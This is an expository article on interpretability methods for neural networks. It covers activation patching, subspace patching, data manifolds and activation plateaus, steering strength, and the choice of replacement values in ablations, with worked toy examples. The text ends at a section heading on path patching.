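# Causal interventions on the internal states of neural networks, and keeping modified states natural

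## Networks, internal states and interventions

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetical steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called weights, are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer, so someone who has every weight of a network may still not know how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In one of its main experiments, a researcher runs the network on some input, changes a few of the intermediate numbers partway through, lets the rest of the computation continue, and observes the effect on the output. This change is called a causal intervention. If altering one part of the network changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris", that part is presumably involved in producing the answer. How much more the researcher can conclude depends on the details of the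 change, especially on whether the altered numbers resemble any that the network produces by itself.

### States, layers and the residual stream

For most purposes a network is a chain. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write it as a recursion:

h₀ = x,  hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, n,  y = hₙ

Here x is the input, y is the output, and each h is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). A *site* is a chosen place in the network, and the network's *state* at a site is the vector it computes there during one run. Many papers call this state an "activation".

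Most experiments in this literature use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a vector for each token to a vector for its position. The sum is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a vector of fixed length that runs from the bottom of the network to the top. The *layers* add to this stream and never overwrite it. In each layer, the *attention heads* first read the streams at the current and earlier positions and carry information from there to the current one. The *MLP block* (for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the values of its neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix, W_out,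 to return to the length of the stream.

Each block adds its output to the stream, so the last state is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) builds its method on this decomposition. It also lets researchers treat a single head or neuron as a unit to remove or swap, as *Weight Patching* (2026) does. But a head in layer 8 works from a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 7, so changing an early term changes later ones too.

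To predict the next token, the network multiplies the last state by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the *logits*, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. A *logit difference* is the logit of one token minus that of another, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers like this measure because raising both logits equally does not change it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a language model given "The nurse said that" assigned 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he", so the logit difference (he minus she) was about −2.0. With "man" in place of "nurse", it assigned 2.4% to "she" and 31.5% to "he", a difference of about +2.6.

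### Setting a variable and observing it

The vocabulary of interventions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), he defines a structural causal model as having background variables whose values come from outside the model, a set of inner variables, a function for each inner variable that computes its value from other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this means erasing the arrows that point into X. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) examines exactly when these two descriptions agree.

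A toy network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) makes a convenient case. It takes three digits p, q and r and has three neurons:

A = p + q,  B = p + q + r,  C = r

The output equals B and does not depend on A or C. In the causal model of this network, the digits are the background variables, the neurons and the output are the inner variables, and the weights determine the functions. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes the same correspondence for multi-layer perceptrons in general. On the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons take the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Under do(B = 15), the output becomes 15, while A and C stay at 3. Under do(A = 18), the output is still 6.

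If we instead only observe that A = 18 in a run on digits, p and q must both be 9, so the output lies between 18 and 27. Observing a high A therefore tells us a lot about the output, even though setting A high does not change it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, treats this difference between acting and conditioning as fundamental.

Much research on networks observes their states without changing them. For example, researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's state. In the toy network, probes on A and C would perfectly recover p + q and r respectively, although neither neuron affects the output. So a probe can show that information is present at a site, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

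In trained networks, too, probes can find information at many sites while revealing little or nothing about where the network uses it. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied BERT, a transformer from Google, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers", and the right answer depended on how the two words relate. Probes recovered that relation at 34 of the 36 sites tried. In the follow-up by Geiger and colleagues, on a harder set of sentences, probes for the relation between two noun phrases succeeded at nearly all the sites, while interventions identified only a few. The interventions therefore narrowed the search much more than the probes did, although a failed intervention is weaker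 evidence than a successful one, since the network may keep the same information in several places or in different places for different inputs.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger causal claims than their methods support.

### Why counterfactuals are easy here

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in the same case had something been different. In medicine nobody can check one directly, because a patient who took drug A cannot also have taken drug B instead at the same moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and get around it by estimating averages over groups. Vig and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise for a network, because the experimenter can run the same input twice, once unchanged and once with any variable set to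 any value, and compare the results. Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason. Researchers can therefore compute the effect of an intervention on a single run, and they need to estimate only when they generalize from the average over a sample of prompts to other prompts.

In Pearl's scheme, answering a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the background factors behind the observed case, make the change, and work out the consequences with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step and lacks the structural model that the others need. This seems too strict for the network's own variables, because the input is the only background factor, the experimenter holds it fixed, and the weights are the structural model. The objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept that the vector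 is supposed to represent. Computation alone can show that the output would have been "Rome" with a particular vector at layer 5. Claiming that the network would have answered "Rome" had it taken the landmark to be the Colosseum also requires an argument that the vector stands for the landmark and for nothing else that matters.

### One patch, step by step

The replacement value can be zero, an average or random noise, but it is most often a value that the network itself computed on another input. Using a value from another input is called *activation patching*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts about landmarks. The *source input*, "The Eiffel Tower is in", supplies the replacement, and the *base input*, "The Colosseum is in", is the one under test. The site can be the residual stream at the last word, "in", after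 some middle layer.

1. Run the network on the source input. It answers "Paris". Save the state at the site, h_source.
2. Run it on the base input. It answers "Rome". Record the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, which is negative.
3. Run the base input again. Everything up to the site is the same as before. At the site, replace h_base with h_source and let the remaining layers compute from there.
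4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 2.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the patched site contained information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, and that information was enough to determine the answer. The patch doesn't test the effect of features the prompts share, such as being in English or asking for a place, because it leaves them unchanged.

The effect of a patch depends on its site. In the first layers, the stream at "in" holds little besides the word "in", so the patch should do almost nothing. After the last layer, the patch must give "Paris", because only the conversion to logits remains and it is applied to the source's vector. The informative results come from the layers in between, and researchers usually repeat the patch over many layers, positions and components to see where the effect begins. In the middle layers, the streams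 at the earlier words still contain information about the Colosseum, which later attention heads can read, so a patch may have a partial effect or none even at a site that matters.

### Patching part of a state

The patch above replaces the entire state, a vector of several hundred numbers that holds many pieces of information at once. Often the hypothesis is about only one of them, such as the city. Many researchers suspect that networks encode such a piece along a *direction* in the space of states, or in a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of a few directions. The directions need not line up with individual neurons.

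Two dimensions are enough to show the mechanics. Let the base state be (2, 1) and the source state (1, 8), and take the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1. The *projection* of a state on v measures how far the state extends along v. To compute it, multiply matching entries and add, an operation called the dot product:

v·h_base = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
v·h_source = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7

To patch along v, move the base state along v until its projection equals the source's, and change nothing at right angles to v:

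h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

With these numbers the result is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). Its projection on v is 7, as in the source, and its projection on the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −1, as in the base. For a subspace with several mutually perpendicular directions of length 1, the formula adds one such correction for each direction. If the directions span the whole space, the formula returns h_source, which is the same as ordinary patching.

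The state (5, 5) is neither the base state nor the source state. Patching a whole state at a site inserts a vector that the network produced on some input, but patching only part of a state creates a hybrid that the network might not produce on any input.

The patch's effect depends on the next computation. Suppose this computation multiplies the state by the row (4, −3). The base state gives 4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 5, and the patched state also gives 4 × 5 − 3 × 5 = 5, because (4, −3) times v is zero. The vectors that a matrix sends to zero form its *null space*, and adding any of them to a state, however large, leaves the result unchanged. If the next computation instead adds the state's two numbers, the base gives 3, the source 9 and the patched state 10, so the patch changes the result and overshoots the source.

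The neurons of a transformer's MLP block are the standard example of an internal state that can be changed in some directions without effect. They affect the rest of the network only through the output matrix W_out, so, as Makelov and colleagues point out, a patch along a direction v with W_out v = 0 leaves the block's output unchanged. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in this research, W_out maps 3,072 neurons to a stream of 768 numbers, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. A probe may find information there, but the network cannot use it.

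### Where the method came from

Patching was described as a thought experiment before it was used on networks. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To measure how much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin, the *mediator*, Pearl proposed withholding the drug and giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. Any change in recovery is the natural indirect effect. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery when patients receive the drug but their aspirin is kept at the level they would have taken without it. This is difficult with people because the experimenter would have to observe the same patient with and without treatment, and Pearl noted that such repeat tests are "rarely feasible".

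Causal mediation analysis requires setting an intermediate variable, the mediator, to a chosen value, which is trivial in a neural network. Vig and colleagues used the method in 2020 to study gender bias in language models, chiefly GPT-2. In one example, the treatment changes "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that", and the mediator is a neuron or attention head. To measure the indirect effect, they ran the nurse sentence with the chosen component set to its value from the man sentence, which is activation patching with the nurse sentence as base. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, setting the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of setting all 144.

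Geiger and colleagues arrived at the same operation in the same year while asking a different question, whether BERT carries out a particular algorithm. They replaced a vector from one sentence pair with the vector from another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm would predict. They called this an *interchange intervention*. Their 2021 paper with Lu tied the test to a formal theory of when a simple causal model describes a complicated one. Geiger and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues, who altered a network's hidden states before either group. In 2018, they used probes to adjust the states of a recurrent language model, which improved its subject-verb agreement.

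*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) still separates the literature into these two lines, causal abstraction and mediation. "Interchange intervention", "activation patching", "resample ablation" and "causal tracing" can all mean the operation described here, although "causal tracing" often refers to a variant that first corrupts the input with random noise. Many papers call the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted", which is confusing when both are ordinary sentences. The names "base" and "source" avoid this problem.

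## The map from internal states to outputs, and the states that occur

An intervention puts a vector at a site, and the layers after the site turn that vector into an output. These layers can process any vector of the right length, but real inputs produce only some of these vectors. The conclusions a researcher can draw from an intervention depend on how the later layers behave both on vectors that real inputs produce and on vectors that they don't.

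### The downstream map

For a fixed base input x and site, the *downstream map* F takes a vector h, substitutes it for the state the network computed at the site, and runs the remaining layers. F gives the ordinary output when h is the network's own state, and the result of patching the whole state when h is h_source. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, write the map as F_p(X). Here p is a prompt, X replaces the residual stream at the last position after the first layer, and F_p(X) is the stream at that position after the last layer.

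The subscript p matters because later attention heads also read the streams at other positions, which still come from the base input. The same vector can lead to different outputs in different prompts. For this reason, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) holds the reference input and every unpatched state at the layer fixed when defining its version of the map.

Let ψ be a number computed from the output of F, such as a logit difference. Moving the state by a very small vector v changes ψ by about ∇ψ·v, where the gradient ∇ψ lists how fast ψ changes with each entry of the state. But patches are rarely that small. They often move a state as far as the distance between the states of two unrelated inputs, and finding the change in ψ over such distances requires running F.

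### The states that inputs produce

A distribution of inputs, such as web text or prompts about landmarks, induces a distribution of states at the site. The probability of a region is the probability of drawing an input whose state falls there. The *support* of the state distribution is the set of points for which every neighbourhood has positive probability. These points are the *natural states*, and together they form the *data manifold*.

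In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface of some dimension. Applied to the natural states of a language model, the term expresses the hypothesis that these states lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The states themselves are isolated points, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length allow only finitely many inputs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, assume a low-dimensional set M such that a state lies within distance ε of M with probability at least 1 − δ. The set may curve, so a straight line between two natural states can leave it.

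F restricted to natural states is a different function from F on all vectors, and ordinary use of a network reveals only the restricted one. Two networks could give the same outputs on every natural state but different outputs on all other vectors, and a user who drew inputs from the chosen distribution would not notice the difference.

The manifold depends on the choice of input distribution. Xu and colleagues define theirs relative to inputs that the model handles stably. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, include any state that some input can produce, so for them even a prompt of random characters yields a natural state. A prompt about chemistry yields a state that may be far from the manifold of landmark prompts but on the manifold of web text. A claim that a state is "off-manifold" is therefore incomplete without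 a named distribution. Researchers also have to estimate the manifold from a sample, and a state far from everything in the sample may still be the natural state of a rare input.

### A network with three units

A tiny network from Makelov and colleagues makes the gap between the two functions exact. Its input is a single number x, its state has three units, and its output is y:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2·h₂ + h₃

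The second unit is always 0 and the third always equals x, so the network copies its input. If x can be any number, the natural states form a line containing points such as (1, 0, 1), (5, 0, 5) and (−2, 0, −2). Wu and colleagues call this line the "data-induced submanifold". If x only ranges from 0 to 1, the submanifold is just the segment of the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1).

On the line, three formulas for the output agree perfectly:

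y = h₁  y = h₃  y = 2·h₂ + h₃

Suppose someone could record the units and the output on every possible input, but could neither read the weights nor intervene. The recordings would fit any formula y = a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c·h₃ with a + c = 1. The value of b is free because h₂ never varies, and only the sum of a and c matters because h₁ and h₃ always move together. The three formulas differ at the vector (1, 1, 5), where they give 1, 5 and 7, and F gives 7. But no input produces this vector or any other state off the line, and only those states can be used to determine which unit the output depends on.

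One could reply that the weights settle the matter, since the weight on h₁ is zero. They do settle what F is. They don't settle how to describe the computation on natural runs, because the same formula can be regrouped:

2·h₂ + h₃ = 2(h₁ + h₂) − 2·h₁ + h₃

On a natural run, the right-hand side is 2x − 2x + x. In this description, the sum h₁ + h₂ carries the input and contributes to the output, but another term cancels its contribution. Makelov and colleagues also mention this reading, in which two subspaces have effects that normally cancel, but they find it implausible that such pairs are as common in real networks as their results would require. Wu and colleagues accept it more readily. They describe the toy network as a case of "multiple abstraction", where one function has more than one valid causal description, and they attribute this to the lack of a preferred basis in linear algebra.

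Wu and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to know how a network computes should study variation along the line, and they add that interchange interventions stay on it by construction. This is true of whole-state patching, but subspace patching can leave the line. For example, copying only h₃ from (5, 0, 5) into (1, 0, 1) gives (1, 0, 5), which is off the line.

### Two senses of "on-manifold"

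Researchers use "on-manifold" in two senses. A state is on-manifold if it is close to states that real data produce. An intervention is on-manifold if it uses only computation that the network performs on real data.

Ordinary software illustrates the second sense. Some of a program's code runs in normal use, and some would run only if someone changed the program's memory by hand. To explain why the program printed a certain number, we need only the code that ran. A programmer who flips an internal flag may trigger an error routine that no user ever reaches, which reveals a fact about the program but does not explain the printed number.

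The two senses can disagree in either direction. If the inputs of the three-unit network range from 0 to 1, the state (5, 0, 5) is far from every natural state, so a test based on distance would reject it. The state is harmless, though, because the output still comes through h₃, as it does on every natural run. The opposite error can occur if the network also has a neuron that contributes 1000 · max(0, h₂ − 0.01) to the output. This neuron contributes nothing on real inputs, but it adds 10 to the output in the state (1, 0.02, 1). A test based on distance would accept this misleading state because it is only 0.02 away from a natural one.

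Distance is easier to measure, but the computational sense is more relevant to explanation. The computational sense is hard to define for a network because every weight takes part in every run, even if it only multiplies a zero. The closest equivalent to code that does not execute is a neuron whose output is exactly zero. Distributed directions have no equally clear test, because what counts as a separate component depends on the choice of basis. Staying on-manifold in the computational sense is also not always desirable. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off, so someone searching for one wants to find computation that ordinary inputs do not use.

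### Plateaus around natural states

The harm from leaving the manifold depends partly on how quickly F changes there. Since 2024, researchers have measured this rate by moving a natural state a in some direction d and comparing F(a + αd) with F(a) as the step length α grows. In a common variant, they rotate the state towards d, which keeps its length constant.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and changed the residual stream near the bottom of the network. They used KL divergence to measure how far the changes shifted the model's predicted probability distribution. When they moved the state in random directions, the predictions barely changed until it had turned by about 40°, a distance of two thirds of its own length. They called this flat region an *activation plateau*.

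A flat start alone would be weak evidence of a plateau, because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change and so looks flat near zero for any smooth network. The better evidence is that the same perturbations showed no plateau when Heimersheim and Mendel started from random vectors instead of natural states.

They had looked for plateaus because of a theory about *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more features than a state has dimensions. Features must then overlap, and later layers would need some error correction to stop small overlaps from building up. A commenter objected that the results would follow without any superposition. Heimersheim partly agreed but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain them. The post acknowledges that the plateau result may only mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

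Janiak and colleagues instead moved in a straight line from one natural state, A, to another, B, and measured how far the final state had moved from its starting value:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖, for α from 0 to 1

Janiak and colleagues moved the internal state of a small Qwen2 model gradually from its value for one prompt to its value for another. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output stayed close to its value for the first prompt, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to its value for the second. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They infer that dissimilar prompts lie in separate *stable regions*, while similar ones share a region.

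On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models showed an almost straight line, so training creates the plateaus. The regions also seem large, since the path between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates changed sign along the way. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Janiak and colleagues note that Gemma, a Google model family, did not show the same pattern.

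Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. Freezing the outputs of the attention blocks at their average along the path changed little, but freezing the outputs of the MLP blocks made the plateaus disappear. A version of the model without normalization layers had almost identical plateaus.

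The later layers can still produce a sensible output when a patch moves the state fairly far off the manifold, so an unnatural state doesn't necessarily ruin an experiment. This also means that a sensible output doesn't prove the state was natural. A patch that has no effect on the output may still have changed a relevant feature without pushing the state over a boundary.

### Direction and distance

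A plateau extends further in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel found that outputs changed sooner when they moved a state towards another natural state than when they moved it towards a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural states. (The covariance records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together.) This suggested that real differences between inputs lie along *sensitive directions*, to which the later layers respond more.

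The result did not hold up well. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that a step from the base state towards any target follows the direction x_target − x_base, so it also subtracts some of the base state, which has a large effect by itself. They replaced this direction with the difference between two other states and tested about 2 million tokens at layer 6. Natural and covariance-matched random states now gave almost the same curve. Both still had more effect than completely random directions, which ignore how states vary. Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in its sensitive-directions result.

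The new baseline also largely resolved a puzzle about *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks that approximate a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee had found that replacing a state with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance, and he called the errors "pathological". Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap, but it mostly vanished when they compared the errors with changes along directions in which states actually vary, though how closely the effects matched differed from layer to layer. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original state, which is another reason not to think of the errors as random noise. Two vectors at the same distance from a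 natural state can thus have very different effects, so distance alone is a poor measure of how disruptive an intervention is.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied the same question with a more careful design and six models of up to 9 billion parameters. They built candidate feature directions by averaging the difference between the states for paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They measured how far they had to rotate a state towards one of these directions, or towards a mixture of two, before the plateau ended.

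Their model of the boundary has an exponent p. If a step of length 1 along either direction alone ends the plateau, a step with components a and b ends it when

|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1

When p = 2, only the total length matters, but when p is above 2, a mixture has to go further than a pure direction. The sentence-pair directions gave p of about 2.3, while random directions and the directions of greatest variation gave about 2. This supports the idea that the later layers treat some directions as features, but the effect is small, since an even mixture has to go only about 5% further at p = 2.3. The raw differences between directions are much larger, with KL divergence differing by a factor of up to 70 between the least and the most responsive.

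*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that high variance does not by itself make a direction matter. It studies how sharply the path of states bends from one token to the next. Bending the path along directions in which the states had been moving changed the uncertainty of the next prediction in a consistent way, while bending it within the directions of greatest variation, or within random ones, had no consistent effect.

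The most detailed account so far is *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026). They sent circles of vectors through several layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and recorded where the layers stretched or compressed them. Natural states sat in separate *basins*, regions that the layers compress, and between any two basins was a barrier that the layers strongly stretch. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the natural states usually shared one basin.

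Natural states also grew moderately in length from layer to layer, whereas the synthetic ones often shrank. At the layer where this difference was clearest in each model, a randomly chosen natural state grew more than a randomly chosen synthetic one at least 96% of the time. Giving a replacement vector the right mean and covariance therefore doesn't make it a natural state, and later layers process it differently. After more layers, the growth of the synthetic states approached the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a drift back towards natural regions. If they are right, a state can be off-manifold where the researcher inserts it and close to natural a few layers later.

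### How far steering can go

*Steering* means changing a model's states to control its output, usually by adding a fixed vector multiplied by a strength m. Increasing m moves the states further from where they started. Usually, low strengths have little effect and high ones make the text incoherent, as in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026).

Xu and colleagues explain this pattern by "validity decay". Their experiments measure two quantities separately. *Preference* is the log-odds of a completion that shows the target trait against a matched one that shows the opposite, for example a positive and a negative restaurant review. *Utility* is the log-odds that the model produces either of the two rather than something else, such as gibberish. As m grew, preference rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell on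 both sides.

In their account, each state has a validity between 0 and 1 that falls with its distance from the manifold and describes how reliably the later layers can decode it. For positive m, the average validity is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)⁻ᵖ

where m₊ is the strength at which the line of steered states meets the manifold, L sets how far the line can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops (this p is unrelated to the exponent above). Negative strengths have their own three constants. The two measured quantities are then

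preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + b
utility = β′·D(m) + b′

Steering changes preference directly through αm, but it changes utility only through D. With m₊ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, α = 1 and β = b = 0, strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 give preferences of 4, 5, 4 and about 2.4, so preference falls as strength increases beyond 10.

The formulas fit the curves from two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most settings. This supports the manifold less than it appears to, because the fits use the strength m and the measured log-odds but no measured distance from the manifold. The preference curve also has nine adjustable constants, and could fit a smooth decline with some other cause just as well.

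Experiments that use the geometry directly are more informative. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares two routes between groups of states that encode different number distributions. Steering in a straight line took the outputs far from the family of distributions under study, whereas following a curve fitted to the natural states kept them much closer. Finlayson and colleagues chose a separate strength for each state, up to a fixed maximum, so that the steered state landed at the bottom of the deepest basin in the steering direction. Their results suggest that the basins matter, but that a well-tuned fixed strength gives most of the benefit. When they steered from English to Chinese on web text, the model's top choice was a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia text, the gain was only one percentage point.

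*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) finds that the usable range of steering strengths depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer and the model, and on how much loss of other abilities the experimenter will accept.

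## What to put in place of a state

Every intervention needs a replacement value, and the choice can change the size and even the sign of the measured effect. The three-unit network from the previous section is an example. Its state is h = (x, 0, x) and its output is y = 2·h₂ + h₃. Suppose x is 1 or 5 with equal probability and a researcher replaces only h₃. Because h₂ is 0, the output then equals the replacement value.

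| Replacement for h₃ | Output when x = 1 | Output when x = 5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Original value plus noise ε (mean zero) | 1 + ε | 5 + ε | variance of ε |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value on a randomly drawn input | 1 or 5 | 1 or 5 | 8 |
| Value on the other input | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Best constant | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last column compares the new output with the original. The unit h₃ has the same function in every row, so the differences come entirely from the replacement.

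### Six replacement values

*Zero ablation* sets a component's output to a vector of zeros. It tests what the network would do if the component added nothing to the residual stream. But zero has no special meaning for a network, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out. If a head's output always stays close to some large vector, zeroing the head removes that constant part along with the part that varies. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, suggests zero ablation when no matched pair of inputs is available and labels it out-of-distribution "by construction". That label is usually fair, but h₂ in the toy network is 0 on every input, so zeroing it leaves the state unchanged.

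*Noise* is most common in causal tracing. The researcher adds Gaussian noise to the starting vectors of the key words in a prompt, typically with three times the standard deviation of such vectors, then puts back internal states from the run without noise, one at a time, to find which carry enough information to restore the answer. Noise can push a state in directions along which natural states never vary. In the toy network, adding noise ε to h₂ changes the output by 2ε, whereas the other five replacements all leave h₂ at 0.

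*Mean ablation* replaces the component's state with its average over a dataset. This removes what differs between the inputs and keeps what they share, so it tests whether the network needs the component's input-specific information. The average of several natural values may be a value that no input produces, like the 3 in the table. Mean ablation can also leak information when researchers average separately at each word position, as they often do. If only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the average there is that prompt's own state.

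*Resample ablation* replaces the component's value with its value on a randomly drawn input. This tests the same thing as mean ablation, but with a value that really occurs. The resulting hybrid state, such as (1, 0, 5) in the toy network, may still be unnatural.

Patching from a *matched source input* narrows the test to what differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a source in Italian would locate where the network represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it handles the landmark. Because the two prompts share almost everything else, the patched run usually stays closer to natural states than a run patched with zeros or averages. However, researchers have to construct suitable pairs for each task, which is hard for behaviour more general than filling in a name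 or a number.

*Optimal ablation* comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = argminₐ E[ L(output with the component set to a, original output) ]

L measures the difference between the two outputs, and gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds a*. In the table, a* equals the mean because the output is linear in h₃ and the loss is squared error. If the output were h₃², the original outputs would be 1 and 25. The mean would give 9 for both inputs, while the best constant, √13, would give 13 and reduce the mean squared error from 160 to 144. Optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without the component's information. The formula does not require a* to be near natural values.

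### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson explain why the choice of replacement matters so much by splitting the effect of an ablation in two. *Deletion* removes information that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one, or leave the network with contradictory information that no training input produced.

Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and uses a single component to assign them label probabilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without that component's information, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), whose KL divergence from the original output is log 2, about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label probability 1 and the divergence is infinite.

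To measure how important a component is, we want the deletion effect alone. Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total, and optimal ablation, their method, always gives the lowest expected loss of any total ablation. This is because the expected loss from a random replacement independent of the input is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. They attribute any loss above this minimum to spoofing. In the table, the zero-ablation error of 13 would then consist of 4 from deletion and 9 from spoofing, and the random-resampling error of 8 would consist of 4 from each.

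This definition does not match the distinction between natural and unnatural states. Li and Janson argue that almost any change to a single component is out-of-distribution, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine its value almost exactly. Such a change is harmless if the later computation treats the old and new values alike. In the toy network, changing (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 1) moves the state off the natural line but doesn't affect the output. Patching in the whole state (5, 0, 5) keeps the state on that line but still spoofs the network, which then answers 5 when the input is 1.

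Their measurements suggest that spoofing accounts for most of the loss under the usual methods. They used *indirect object identification* (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. It was 88.9% of the loss under matched-source patching, but the average loss was about eight times lower under optimal ablation (0.0035 against 0.0296). This suggests that the two methods give roughly similar losses for most components and very different losses for a few.

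I would not read all of that gap as spoofing, though.

The search for a* can also find a value that activates a mechanism the network doesn't normally use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

Another option is to use dropout, which randomly sets components to zero during training. Zero would then indicate missing information. But this would produce a different network, which would probably spread each computation over more components and be harder to interpret.

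### Damaging and restoring

A researcher with two matched prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't, can patch in either direction. *Damaging* copies states from the second prompt into a run on the first, and shows which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour. It is often called "noising", even when it involves no noise. *Restoring* ("denoising") copies states from the first prompt into a run on the second, and shows which components are sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

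Heimersheim and Nanda stress that damaging and restoring a component are not symmetric. Let A and B be components that equal 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and let component C combine them. If C = A AND B, damaging A alone on the first prompt gives 0 AND 1 = 0, which breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone on the second gives 1 AND 0 = 0, which has no effect. If C = A OR B, damaging A gives 0 OR 1 = 1, so A looks unimportant, while restoring A gives 1 OR 0 = 1, which reveals its role. Both patterns occur in real networks, where a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and backup heads that compensate for damage behave like an OR gate.

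Restoring one component can also be sufficient to recover the answer even when the answer depends on others. In another of their examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer because its restored value already reflects the head's output. Damaging components instead reveals the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

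### Path patching

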